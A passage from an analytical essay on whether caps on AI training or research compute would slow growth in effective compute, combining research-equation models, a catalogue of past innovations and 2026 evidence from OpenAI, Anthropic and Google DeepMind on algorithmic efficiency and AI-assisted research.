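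AI companies could do much of this with little extra training. They presumably have scaling curves for their older methods, so Davidson's correction needs only one more run, at a third of the new model's compute in his example. Forethought's *Bottlenecks to an Intelligence Explosion in a Data Centre* (2026), a podcast with Davidson and his colleague James Tillman, argues for publishing such data, which companies currently keep private. Tadepalli likewise calls better data on efficiency progress in frontier models essential. Applying Davidson's correction once would show how much the growth of training runs had inflated a single year's gain. A company would have to repeat it at the same compute budget for several years to learn whether the gains shrink when runs stay the same size.

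## Would a cap slow algorithmic research as well?

Researchers test new methods by training models, so a cap on compute could slow the growth of the efficiency multiplier, A, as well as the growth of training runs. A cap on final training runs alone would leave companies free to run as many experiments as they can pay for, and might even speed up research a little. A cap on all the compute used for research and training would probably slow research, but the main estimates of how much differ widely.

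### Where the compute goes

The final training run, which produces the released model, uses a small part of a company's compute. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, put the final run's share of research and development (R&D) compute spending at about 10% for OpenAI in 2024, 12% for Z.ai and 23% for MiniMax, the latter two both Chinese companies. The rest pays for experiments at various scales, synthetic data and models that the companies never release.

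The OpenAI figure is rough. Press reports gave $3 billion for training compute in 2024 and $1 billion for research compute, but the research figure was one year's portion of a cost spread over "multiple years". Epoch AI guessed that this meant two years, which brought total R&D compute to $5 billion. It estimated that final runs cost about $500 million. The largest of them, GPT-4.5, used between 40,000 and 100,000 H100 chips for 90 to 165 days, at $1.50 to $3 per chip-hour. Its cost was therefore about $130 million if all the low values are used and $1.2 billion if all the high ones are. Denain and Wu add that experiments account for a smaller share of operations than of spending, because chips sit idle more often during experiments.

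Most R&D compute is used outside the final training run, so a cap that counts only the FLOP used to train a released model would not limit it.

### A cap on final runs alone

According to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5 but GPT-6 probably won't*, OpenAI used a smaller final run for GPT-5 than for GPT-4.5, while its projected R&D compute spending rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025. OpenAI chose this combination, and a cap on final runs would push every leading developer toward it.

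The extra compute for experiments would be modest at first, because the final run used only a tenth of R&D compute. Cancelling that run would free enough to expand everything else by 11%. The effect is larger if final runs would otherwise have taken a growing share of compute. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* suggests that companies could keep final runs growing fivefold a year for another year or two by giving them a larger share of their chips. Suppose R&D compute triples each year, as OpenAI's total compute spending should in 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer*. After two years, final runs growing fivefold would take 28% of R&D compute. Under the 0.2 OOMs/year growth cap they would take 3%, leaving about a third more for experiments.

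*Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), a model of how long AI agreements could hold, assumes that quadrupling research compute only doubles the pace of research. On that assumption, a third more compute would speed up research by about 16%.

Such a cap might also help researchers by letting them run more full-size tests. If a method has to be tested in a run close to the size of the final one, each test takes more compute as final runs grow. Under a cap, the compute needed for a full-size test would stop growing while the company's R&D compute kept growing. A company whose R&D compute is now ten times that of its final run could do the equivalent of ten full-size runs. After three years of fourfold annual growth in R&D compute, it could do 640.

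So if the cap covers only final runs, there is little reason to expect the threefold yearly gain in A to fall for lack of experiments. It might still fall because some methods save more in larger runs. The earlier figure of 4.75-fold growth in effective compute under the growth cap assumes that the cap covers only final runs.

### The research equation

To see what a wider cap would do, one needs a rule that connects experiments to progress. "Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns", by Whitfill and colleagues, takes one from the economist Charles Jones, who proposed it in 1995 for research in general:

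dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ

The left side is the speed at which the efficiency multiplier A rises. E is experiment compute, the FLOP spent per year on testing ideas. The exponent λ describes the return to doing more research at once. When λ is below 1, doubling E less than doubles the speed, because parallel projects partly duplicate each other. The exponent β, which is unrelated to the β in the scaling law, describes how much harder new ideas become to find as A rises. When β is positive, a constant research effort raises A by a smaller percentage each year, whereas the percentage would stay the same if β were zero.

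The equation does not include human researchers. Whitfill and colleagues assume that compute is the bottleneck in research, partly because this is plausible and partly because it keeps the mathematics simple. Other models include both researchers and compute. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) describes two earlier forecasting models, one by Davidson and one by Epoch AI, in which experiment compute is one of several inputs to research.

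Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate of efficiency, g_A:

g_A ∝ E^λ / A^β

Now let experiment compute grow at a steady rate, g_E. If A^β grows more slowly than E^λ, the fraction rises and efficiency speeds up. If A^β grows faster, the fraction falls and efficiency slows down. Either way the two end up growing at the same rate, so that β × g_A = λ × g_E, and in the long run

g_A = (λ/β) × g_E

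These growth rates are continuous, meaning each is the natural logarithm of a yearly growth factor, so fourfold growth a year is a rate of ln 4, or about 1.39. The yearly growth factor for efficiency equals the yearly growth factor for experiment compute raised to the power λ/β.

### What the equation implies for a cap on all compute

As an illustration, suppose efficiency tripled each year while experiment compute quadrupled. Then λ/β is ln 3/ln 4, or about 0.79. If a cap now limits growth in all R&D compute to 1.58-fold a year, efficiency eventually grows by 1.58^0.79, or 1.44-fold a year. Compute for final runs can also grow 1.58-fold a year, so effective compute grows about 2.3-fold a year, less than half the 4.75-fold growth in the earlier calculation.

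Efficiency growth would fall to its long-run rate gradually. On the day the cap starts, researchers would have the same chips as the day before, and efficiency would still be rising threefold a year. Whitfill and colleagues can ignore this adjustment because, at recent growth rates, half of it happens within months. Under the growth cap, it would be slower. With β equal to 1, efficiency would rise 2.3-fold in the first year, 1.8-fold in the second and 1.5-fold in the fifth. As growth neared its long-run rate, the remaining gap would take nearly two years to halve.

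Under a freeze on all compute, E stays constant and only the growing difficulty of finding ideas matters. Setting A to A₀ at the start, when its growth rate is g₀, the equation becomes g_A = g₀ × (A₀/A)^β, which has the solution

A/A₀ = (1 + β × g₀ × t)^(1/β)

With g₀ = ln 3 and β = 1, efficiency rises 6.5-fold in five years, compared with 243-fold if it kept tripling every year. A tenfold gain takes 8 years instead of 2, and a hundredfold gain takes 90 years.

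How much of this to believe depends on β, which we cannot infer from past growth because a steady trend in A and E fixes only the ratio λ/β. The table holds that ratio at 0.79 and varies β. The second row uses λ = 0.5 from *Agreements Have a Clock*, which makes β about 0.63.

| Value of β | Efficiency after five years, all compute frozen | Efficiency after five years, all compute under the growth cap | Effective compute after five years, all compute under the growth cap |
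|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 14-fold | 30-fold | 300-fold |
| 0.63 | 11-fold | 24-fold | 240-fold |
| 1 | 6.5-fold | 17-fold | 170-fold |
| 2 | 3.5-fold | 11-fold | 110-fold |
| Efficiency unaffected by the cap | 243-fold | 243-fold | 2,400-fold |

Under a freeze, efficiency grows more slowly in every row but never stops growing, because the formula has no maximum. The last row differs greatly from the others only because its cap covers all compute rather than just final runs.

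The ratio λ/β is uncertain because it depends on the yearly efficiency gain, which is also uncertain. If efficiency has been growing tenfold a year, which is Anson Ho's best guess, and experiment compute fourfold, then λ/β is 1.66. Under the growth cap, efficiency growth would then settle at 2.1-fold a year and effective compute growth at 3.4-fold.

### The forecasts, and where they might fail

Whitfill and colleagues studied what happens to AI capabilities if companies run short of money for chips, not the effects of a legal cap. In their model, time horizons grow in proportion to R&D compute, so they used OpenAI's spending projections, in which compute growth slows from about 2028. AI models would then reach a one-month time horizon, at the usual 50% success rate, in 2033 instead of 2029. At an 80% success rate, they would reach it seven years later than on the old trend.

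A cap that covered all R&D compute should work the same way. If compute had been growing fourfold a year and a cap slowed that growth to 1.58-fold, time horizons would eventually double about every 21 months instead of every 7.

The forecasts depend on how much training compute lengthens the time horizon when algorithms stay the same. Using Llama and Qwen models, Whitfill and colleagues estimated an exponent of 0.454, so ten times the compute multiplies the time horizon by 2.8. Some of those models were trained on far more text relative to their size than others, and correcting for this raised the share of variation explained by the straight-line fit from 91% to 95%. The exponent also gives a separate estimate of algorithmic progress, including post-training, of 3.5-fold a year (95% interval about 2 to 37).

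Allowing for the flattening of this line at the largest models increased the forecast delay in reaching a one-week time horizon from two years to seven. If the flattening is real, the main forecasts underestimate the delay.

The weakest assumption is probably that compute is the only input. Compute and efficiency both grew steadily, but so did the number of researchers, so the trends alone cannot show whether compute or researchers drove the efficiency gains. In an appendix, Whitfill and colleagues add researchers to the equation and find that halving compute growth would cut time-horizon growth by about 45%, rather than 50%. That calculation gives researchers two-thirds of the weight, but its source, *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (Ho and Whitfill, 2025), gives two-thirds to compute. Correcting this raises the figure only to about 47%.

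The growth rate of staff matters more. Whitfill and colleagues use 1.6-fold a year, whereas Ho and Whitfill use 2.3-fold for OpenAI since late 2022. Ho and Whitfill combine this with growth of 3.7-fold for compute and threefold for efficiency to get a λ/β of about 0.95. If staff kept growing 2.3-fold a year under the growth cap, efficiency growth would settle at about 1.75-fold a year, compared with 1.44-fold in the simple version. Even if all compute were frozen, efficiency would still grow 1.3-fold a year. No company can keep hiring at that rate for long, since its staff would grow seventyfold in five years. AI systems that do research could multiply much faster, and Whitfill and colleagues say their model would then no longer apply.

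The underlying numbers are also uncertain. Ho and Whitfill derived the weight on compute from its share of research spending, which they guess is between 59% and 75%. This assumes that a company spends on each input in proportion to what it contributes. They also count only OpenAI's staff and chips, although the company draws on published research from elsewhere. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) faced the same gaps in the data a year later in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*. They used threefold growth for efficiency, researchers and experiment compute alike, which makes the return to research exactly 1, and noted that nobody outside the companies knows how research spending divides between the inputs.

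The effect of a cap also depends on whether more researchers can make up for missing compute. The calculation with staff assumes that they can to a moderate degree. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) estimated this from company data and got opposite results from two models. In the baseline model, labour replaces compute easily, so a company could respond to a cap on all compute by hiring, and research would slow much less than the equation predicts. In the alternative, which allows for the rising cost of experiments near the frontier, labour hardly replaces compute at all, and the calculation with compute alone would be close to correct. Cunningham and colleagues call the findings inconclusive. They suggest giving research teams random amounts of staff and compute, or, more cheaply, asking managers how much faster they would progress with twice the researchers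 or twice the chips.

### A catalogue of innovations

Barnett instead looked at how much compute past innovations had needed. The study lists 36 pretraining innovations in two openly documented models, Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, and in the earlier models they build on. For each innovation, Barnett added up the FLOP used in all the experiments reported in the original research paper and noted the speed of the hardware.

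Many of the compute totals are tiny by current standards. The experiments in the 2017 transformer paper used 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP in total, on a single machine with eight chips. Grok 4's training run used about twelve million times as much. Eight modern H100 chips running at 40% of their capacity could repeat all the transformer experiments in under four hours.

A quarter of the innovations used a negligible number of FLOP. Most of these do the same arithmetic faster, so researchers can check that the result is as good without training a model. Some need a lot of hardware for a short time. For example, ZeRO, a method for spreading a large model across many chips, needed the equivalent of about 50 H100s. A cap on total FLOP would not stop this research, but a cap on the number of chips might.

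Barnett then asked how many of the 36 would have fitted under various caps. A limit of either the compute used to train GPT-2 or eight H100s would have ruled out only about half. Barnett's doubts about compute caps rest mainly on these two results.

However, among innovations that used more than negligible compute, the FLOP per innovation grew 2.5-fold a year and the hardware used grew 2.1-fold. If these trends continue, the median innovation will take 10²⁴ FLOP and about 1,000 H100s in 2028. That is still well below the 1.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP that the 0.2 OOMs/year target would allow for a single training run that year. The median innovation would not need as much compute as the largest allowed training run until about 2034.

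It is also unclear whether researchers needed the extra compute. Those with more chips tend to run bigger experiments, and Barnett finds that total FLOP rises with the hardware available. Under a cap, researchers would probably run smaller tests and stop the unpromising ones sooner.

### Why the two approaches disagree

The research equation and the catalogue give very different estimates of how much research would slow if a lab had only eight H100s. At $2 per chip-hour, OpenAI's 2024 spending on R&D outside final runs would have been enough to rent about 250,000 H100s for the year. With λ = 0.5, the equation implies that cutting that number to eight would make research about 180 times slower. On the catalogue's approach, if eight H100s allow half of all innovations, and all are equally useful, a threefold yearly gain would become 1.7-fold (the square root of three, because gains multiply).

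Neither number is very reliable, since the equation was never meant for a cut of that size. The more serious problem is that the catalogue counts only successes. A published paper leaves out most of the failed ideas and preliminary tests behind it, which also used compute. The research equation concerns the total, and the small size of a successful experiment is little guide to how many experiments the field ran before it. Barnett acknowledges the omission and calls the figures a lower bound on the compute that researchers used.

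A related difficulty is that many innovations proved useful later, in much larger models than those in the original paper. Josephson gives the example of multi-query attention, which its inventors tested in 2019 mainly on small models, where memory was not a concern. Its value became clear only as models grew. Barnett's total for such a method includes the first tests but leaves out the later work that persuaded developers to rely on it.

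Josephson goes further and argues that the most important advances needed large amounts of compute to develop as well as to validate. The transformer is a poor example, because its first experiments did not need much compute. Davidson has objected that researchers can often extrapolate from small experiments, and that progress has not slowed even though few groups can afford runs at the frontier. Josephson replies that an experiment on a few hundred H100s is small for a leading company but would have been enormous a few years ago, and that it may be just large enough to show which methods improve with scale. This seems right for today's leading companies, and it is a reason to expect that a cap at eight chips would slow research more than the catalogue implies. A cap near current budgets would still allow experiments of this size.

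Barnett's list also leaves out post-training and everything that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google keep secret, and it counts a minor adjustment the same as the transformer. Its conclusion is most reliable when applied to the spread of AI to smaller developers. A group with a few dozen chips can still find useful methods, and no cap on large users of compute will prevent that. The list is much weaker evidence that the leading companies could sustain threefold yearly gains on a fixed research budget.

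### Which cap limits the growth of effective compute?

A cap on final runs limits only training compute, the C in A × C. If a cap instead covers all R&D compute and rises by a factor of g each year, the research equation implies that effective compute grows in the long run by a factor of g^(1 + λ/β) each year, so the cap bounds the growth rate. Freezing the cap (g = 1) brings that rate down towards zero.

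The bound holds only if compute, not the supply of researchers, limits research, and if ideas keep getting harder to find, so that efficiency gains slow when compute stays constant. The cap has to reach everyone whose discoveries the leading developers can use, including universities and companies in other countries, or the experiments will move there. It also has to cover total compute use over time, because if it limited only the size of each experiment and not the number, E could still grow.

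A wide cap is also somewhat stronger than the equation suggests, because a better method improves a model only when somebody spends compute on training with it. A × C leaves out this requirement. In 2026, the AI Futures Project changed its forecasting model to simulate that training explicitly, partly to assess policies that cut compute. As a result, it forecast slower progress after the automation of coding.

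How strict a cap has to be depends heavily on what it covers. If efficiency triples every year, a cap on final runs would have to shrink by almost half annually to hold effective compute to 1.58-fold growth a year. A cap on all R&D compute could rise by 29% a year with the same long-run result if λ/β is 0.79, or by 19% if λ/β is 1.66.

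## Has the efficiency multiplier sped up in 2026?

Progress at some of the leading companies very probably sped up in 2026. The evidence comes mostly from inside the companies, and all of it mixes gains from better algorithms and data (the efficiency multiplier, A) with gains from larger training runs (physical compute, C). No published figure separates the two. The threefold estimate comes from models released up to 2023.

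### OpenAI's loss record

On 22 November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist published the pretraining loss of the company's base models, which have been through pretraining only. Pachocki (2026) argues in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that most AI techniques merely harness an intelligence that comes from learning to predict a very large body of data. On that view, loss tracks the most important part of progress.

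Two days later, METR published an analysis of the figures, *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026). OpenAI had given results for 13 models, beginning with GPT-3.5 in 2022. The researchers fitted two straight lines to these results, leaving out an internal model that appears on the chart. Every model had to predict the same sample of OpenAI's own code, which the company had held back from training. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, which is 7.1 times as fast. METR has since put the ratio between four and ten, depending on how the trend is fitted, according to the Swedish news site Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026).

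These numbers look small because loss is logarithmic. It is the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to each correct token, averaged over all tokens (Raschka, 2026, *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*). A fall of 0.156 means that the model gives the correct token about 17% more probability on average, and a fall of 0.022 means about 2% more. On the two fitted lines, loss fell further in the nine months after the break than in the three years before it.

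### From loss to effective compute

Scaling laws would have predicted a slowdown. Loss follows a power law in compute, which, as Weng (2026), in *Scaling Laws, Carefully*, notes, is a straight line only when both quantities are plotted as logarithms. Let R be the reducible part of the loss, meaning the part above the floor E that even a perfect model would have. Then

R ∝ (A × C)^(−s)

where s is a fitted exponent. If effective compute grows by the same factor every year, R shrinks by the same percentage every year, and the yearly fall gets smaller. Take the exponent of 0.093 that Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues measured for transformers, and the 15-fold yearly growth in effective compute from the earlier calculation without a cap. Each year's fall in loss would then be 22% smaller than the last. OpenAI's loss did the opposite, so if the measurements are sound, the growth of effective compute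 in its pretraining must have sped up a great deal.

Turning the law around gives the conversion from loss to effective compute for any two models:

(A₂ × C₂)/(A₁ × C₁) = (R₁/R₂)^(1/s)

This requires values of E and s for OpenAI's sample of code, and the answer is very sensitive to both. The table below shows yearly growth factors for effective compute, using invented values of R at the time of the break and two values of s: 0.178, which follows from the corrected Chinchilla constants, and 0.093.

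| Reducible loss in February 2026 | Earlier pace, s = 0.178 | Pace since, s = 0.178 | Earlier pace, s = 0.093 | Pace since, s = 0.093 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 1.1 | 2.6 | 1.3 | 6.2 |
| 0.5 | 1.3 | 8.1 | 1.6 | 56 |
| 0.3 | 1.5 | 61 | 2.1 | 2,700 |

A sevenfold steeper line is thus compatible with anything from slow to explosive growth. The columns for the earlier pace are perhaps more informative, since every entry is below three even though effective compute includes larger training runs as well as better methods. Unless the reducible loss was well under 0.3, OpenAI's pretraining improved unusually slowly before 2026, and part of the later speed-up was a recovery from that slow pace.

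Even a reliable figure for effective compute would not show how much of the growth came from efficiency. Suppose effective compute has really grown 8.1-fold a year since February. If OpenAI's pretraining compute grew fivefold a year over the same period, efficiency grew only 1.6-fold a year, slower than the usual estimate. If pretraining compute stayed the same, all of the growth came from efficiency.

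OpenAI's chart plots loss against date, and Raschka asks for the same plot against training FLOP. On that plot, models built with the same methods would lie along one curve, and models built with better methods would fall below it. Pairs of models with equal loss would be more useful still, because the efficiency gain is the ratio of their training compute and can be calculated without E or s.

OpenAI's models seem to include such pairs. Zvi Mowshowitz points out in Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) that loss barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later, and that GPT-4.5 and GPT-5.5 also had similar losses. Between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, efficiency on this measure rose a little over twofold a year if pretraining GPT-5.2 took a tenth of GPT-4's compute, but hardly at all if it took the same amount. OpenAI could settle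 the matter by publishing the pretraining FLOP of each of the 13 models.

### Stored research and a resumed scale-up

The LessWrong writer gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, thinks public information already explains most of the break. OpenAI's Greg Brockman described a model code-named Spud, from about March 2026, as two years of research coming to fruition at once. Many people also believe that OpenAI had failed to scale up its pretraining during those two years. According to gw, the company fixed its pretraining problems, applied two years of ordinary human research at once, and then used the chips it had accumulated in the meantime for a few successively larger runs.

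The timing fits this account. gw infers a gap of five to six months between Spud and the pretraining behind GPT-6.2 Astra. Outside estimates put the largest runs at three to four months each, so a couple of overlapping runs would fill the gap. gw considers the account the leading hypothesis, though not a certain one, and thinks METR should have included it.

If gw is right, A and C both rose quickly in 2026, but neither was necessarily on a permanently faster trend. The two fitted lines together give an average fall of just under 0.05 a year from late 2022 to November 2026, which is about twice the earlier pace rather than seven times. Any methods that save more compute at scale would also have helped more in the larger runs, so some of the rise in A would have depended on C.

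The stored research is the more interesting part of this account for a cap on training compute. It resembles an algorithmic overhang, in which efficiency gains that researchers have already found reach a trained model late and all at once. Anyone tracking OpenAI's loss from 2023 to 2025 would have concluded that its pretraining methods had stalled. gw offers less support for the claim that the research was all "mundane human effort", and AI assistance could have contributed to the later work.

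### A measurement artefact?

Mowshowitz reports that the philosopher Toby Ord suspects the shape of the graph is an artefact of measurement. Mowshowitz doubts this, but mentions two weaknesses in the data.

One possible problem is a failure to correct for a change of tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 used a tokenizer called cl100k, and OpenAI switched to o200k with GPT-4o. The new tokenizer has a larger vocabulary, so each token covers more text and is harder to predict. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a file has a total loss of 500 and takes 1,000 tokens under the old tokenizer, for an average loss of 0.500 per token. If the new one needs only 950 tokens, an equally good model averages 0.526 per token. That difference would cancel more than a year of progress at the early pace.

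An uncorrected tokenizer switch would therefore make the line before 2026 too flat and exaggerate the break. It would not explain why loss fell so quickly afterwards, unless OpenAI changed the tokenizer again.

The other weakness is the small sample of code, which OpenAI acknowledges. Every model predicts the same sample, so an unusually easy or hard file affects them all similarly and distorts comparisons between them less. A bias towards code seems a bigger worry. Raschka gives the share of code in the training mix as an example of the dull work that still improves pretraining. If OpenAI raised that share in 2026, loss would fall faster on its own codebase than on ordinary text, and the chart would overstate the general gain.

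These problems could considerably change the ratio of the two slopes. They are unlikely to explain all of the recent fall, partly because data from a second company also suggest a fall.

### Anthropic's curve, and what loss leaves out

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, published the company's loss curve on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), in response to OpenAI's. According to Techkoll, METR thinks Anthropic's loss also fell faster in 2026, but less clearly than OpenAI's. METR adds that part of the difference may come from the earlier years, when OpenAI's curve was fairly flat and Anthropic's kept falling. The levels aren't directly comparable because the two companies used different test data. Still, the milder break in Anthropic's curve is what gw's account would predict, because Anthropic had kept improving its pretraining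 and OpenAI apparently had not.

Neither curve covers reinforcement learning, the second stage of training. Kaplan reports that large-scale reinforcement learning produced big gains in capability with almost no change in loss. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) gives the clearest example, OpenAI's GPT-4o and its reasoning model o3, which had roughly the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. For comparison, the record score on the Epoch Capabilities Index rose by about 11 points in the eleven months after o3's release, according to Epoch AI's table of leading models.

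Loss therefore misses much of A if A is meant to describe finished models. Judged by loss alone, OpenAI would have appeared to make almost no progress in the years when reasoning models arrived. In 2026, by contrast, loss fell much faster than before while the capability indices kept rising at the same pace. Three METR researchers wrote on 5 December that neither the Epoch Capabilities Index nor METR's own index changed trend when OpenAI's loss did.

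According to Techkoll's summary, they propose that models also differ in how well they use a large number of output tokens. A model that reasons productively for longer can score higher on benchmarks even if its base model has hardly improved, and both indices let models use output tokens freely. The balance between base model quality and this reasoning ability has varied among OpenAI's models. If they are right, better reasoning raised the scores while loss was flat, and in 2026 some of the gains came from better base models instead.

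This is a hypothesis in a research note, a format that METR reviews less thoroughly than its reports. If gains from reasoning slowed just as gains from pretraining sped up, then A for finished models rose by less in 2026 than the loss curve suggests. The indices may also be incomplete, because the capabilities relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure, as Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*.

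### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR staff also spent eleven weeks at Anthropic for METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). They held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025, but would not have been surprised if the true multiple were 1.3 or 3.

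The main evidence is AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Since October 2025, scores have grown 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. METR says this gap may exist because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

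An index of finished models rises with both C and A, so the doubling alone does not measure efficiency. With this in mind, the LessWrong user dprkay (2026) re-plotted METR's data in *dprkay's Shortform*, separating Anthropic's Opus models from Mythos, the larger family that followed. The points fit a sudden jump when Mythos arrived plus a slope 1.63 times the earlier one. METR had already argued against a jump with no change in slope, and dprkay agrees that both are needed. But the jump came with a larger model, so much of it is probably due to compute, and removing it leaves a smaller acceleration to attribute to other factors.

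METR saw Anthropic's data on training compute, but the public cannot, because Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it could speed up other developers. METR adds that much of the redacted material had several plausible interpretations. The closest thing to a public answer is a remark by a METR employee who writes as Tenobrus and was speaking personally. Mowshowitz quotes Tenobrus as saying that gains in compute efficiency, rather than absolute compute, appear to be a very large component of the acceleration in AI research and development. The quoted remark doesn't include a number.

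METR also guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the current acceleration, and called this judgement substantially uncertain. The 80% is a share of the increase in pace, not of all progress, so if the pace has doubled, without AI it would have risen to about 1.2 times the old pace. METR thinks other factors probably influenced the acceleration in late 2025.

Such help is plausible for efficiency in particular. Patel and Han cite the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt's observation that many past improvements in training data look like ones automated researchers could find by training models on different data and keeping what works. Data accounted for most of the efficiency gain in Patel and Han's own experiment.

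Anthropic's own estimate was similar. Its public report in August described the speed-up from AI as significant but less than twofold. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes the private version of that report, where the central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but wrote that the overall speed-up might plausibly exceed two. From the figures in the private version, METR calculated that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a speed-up of 1.97. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but thought they had plausibly crossed its early warning threshold.

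### Reinforcement learning at different times

nostalgebraist, in a 2026 comment in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, doubts that AI assistance is needed to explain Anthropic's doubling. The best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index also began to rise about twice as fast in the middle or later part of 2024, when reasoning models appeared. Broken down by company, that speed-up belonged to OpenAI, which then held the frontier for a while. Anthropic's models showed no sign of it. Their own break came in late 2025 and looks much the same, with a sudden doubling of the slope and a roughly straight line on either side.

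Each company doubled its speed once, so the frontier did not double twice. Nobody credited the 2024 break to coding agents, because they were not yet good enough. nostalgebraist suggests that the later break could be the same event, with large-scale reinforcement learning for reasoning reaching Anthropic about a year after OpenAI.

Epoch AI's study of the earlier acceleration gives this some support. The acceleration coincided with heavier use of reinforcement learning, models that produce reasoning tokens, and more computation when models are run. One of the study's four measures, based on a test called WeirdML V2, showed no acceleration. That test allows a model only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, and Epoch AI suggests that recent reinforcement learning has not focused on such conditions. The acceleration may therefore have depended on a particular kind of training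 and testing rather than on a general rise in efficiency.

The argument is good, but METR had information that nostalgebraist lacks and still attributed most of the current acceleration to AI. The comparison also uses few models per company, and it cannot explain the fall in OpenAI's loss in 2026, because pretraining loss does not depend on reinforcement learning.

If reinforcement learning explains the recent gains, their implications for a cap depend on how they arose. If a company got more from each FLOP of reinforcement learning, A rose. If it mostly used more FLOP for reinforcement learning, C rose, and a cap that counts post-training, as the European Commission's guidelines do, would have limited the gain. The compute used for reinforcement learning can grow very quickly while it is a small share of the total, but it can't keep growing that fast for long once its share is no longer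 small.

### Google DeepMind

Google DeepMind, by contrast, reported in October 2026 that its AI progress had not sped up significantly, even though AI wrote most of its production code, according to Decrypt. Its internal capability index had risen at a steady rate, and humans still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. One model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend. The company credited this to more compute and organisational investment, which is an explanation in terms of C.

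A month later Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the company's leaders, called recursive self-improvement (AI helping to build its successors) a major factor in the company's recent gains, as The News International reported. The steady index need not contradict him, because it is evidence about the pace of progress, not its cause. If new ideas are getting harder to find, AI assistance could be important merely for keeping progress at its old pace.

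### The yearly factor now

A rough calculation shows how fast the multiplier would have to grow if METR's figures are right. Ho, Denain and colleagues assume that capability rises linearly with the logarithm of effective compute. If that holds, and effective compute used to grow 15-fold a year (fivefold growth in C times threefold growth in A), then an index that rises twice as fast implies that effective compute grows 15², or 225-fold, a year. The table applies the same calculation to METR's figures and divides the result in two ways.

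| Speed-up of the index | Growth in effective compute | Growth in A if C still grows fivefold | Growth in A if both speed up equally |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15-fold | 3-fold | 3-fold |
| 1.3 (low figure that would not surprise METR) | 34-fold | 6.8-fold | 4.2-fold |
| 1.4 (all developers) | 44-fold | 8.9-fold | 4.7-fold |
| 1.9 (Anthropic) | 170-fold | 34-fold | 8.1-fold |

If A still grew threefold in a year, a speed-up of 1.4 would require training compute to have grown about 15-fold, and Anthropic's 1.9 would require 57-fold growth. Fifteen-fold growth is conceivable for a company that moved to a much larger model, but 57-fold is very hard to believe. At the other extreme, a 34-fold yearly gain in efficiency is also hard to believe, because it would mean that none of the speed-up came from a jump to a larger model or closer tuning to benchmarks. The threefold starting figure is also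 shaky, because it covers only pretraining, while the index covers everything.

Threefold a year is still the best-documented long-run average for pretraining, but it is probably too low for the leading companies in 2026 when post-training is included. Four- to ninefold a year seems more likely. Anson Ho's best guess in February, tenfold, is just above that range. If A grew ninefold a year under the 0.2 OOMs/year target, effective compute would grow about 14-fold a year, almost as fast as in the earlier calculation with no cap and a threefold gain.

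Whether a rate like that would last under a cap depends on its causes. A company can gain only once from two years of stored research or from its first large-scale use of reinforcement learning, and the cap would make a resumed scale-up illegal. But a cap on final training runs would not remove research help from AI, which grows as models improve. METR's uncertain 80% is therefore the most important number here, and the evidence behind it is largely redacted.

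## Could effective compute run away on a fixed allowance?

Effective compute could in principle run away on a fixed allowance. When AI systems do the research, a better algorithm lets the same chips run more AI researchers, or more capable ones, and they find the next improvement sooner. Progress accelerates if the added research outweighs the growing difficulty of finding new ideas, and otherwise it slows. Some current estimates imply acceleration and others a slowdown. A cap on all research compute makes a slowdown more likely, because AI researchers would still need chips for their experiments.

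### The feedback loop

Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, use "software intelligence explosion" to mean AI progress that keeps accelerating while the amount of hardware stays the same. In their toy model, a fixed stock of chips runs one AI researcher, which writes one paper a month. The first two papers double efficiency, so after two months the same chips can run two researchers.

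If the second doubling takes 6 papers and the third takes 18, two researchers need three months for the second and four researchers need four and a half months for the third. Progress slows even though the workforce doubles each time. If the second and third doublings instead take 3 and 4.5 papers, they last 1.5 months and about 1.1 months, and each later doubling is a quarter shorter than the one before. Including the first doubling, the times add up to eight months, by which point efficiency in the model is infinite. No real system can reach infinite efficiency, so something outside the model would have to stop the growth.

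Eth and Davidson estimate that the chips needed to train a leading model in early 2025 could afterwards run hundreds of thousands of copies of it, so the workforce of AI researchers could be very large from the start. But the copies might be slow researchers. If an AI had to think for thousands of seconds to match one second of an expert's thought, ten million copies would do the work of only a few thousand people.

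### Adding labour to the research equation

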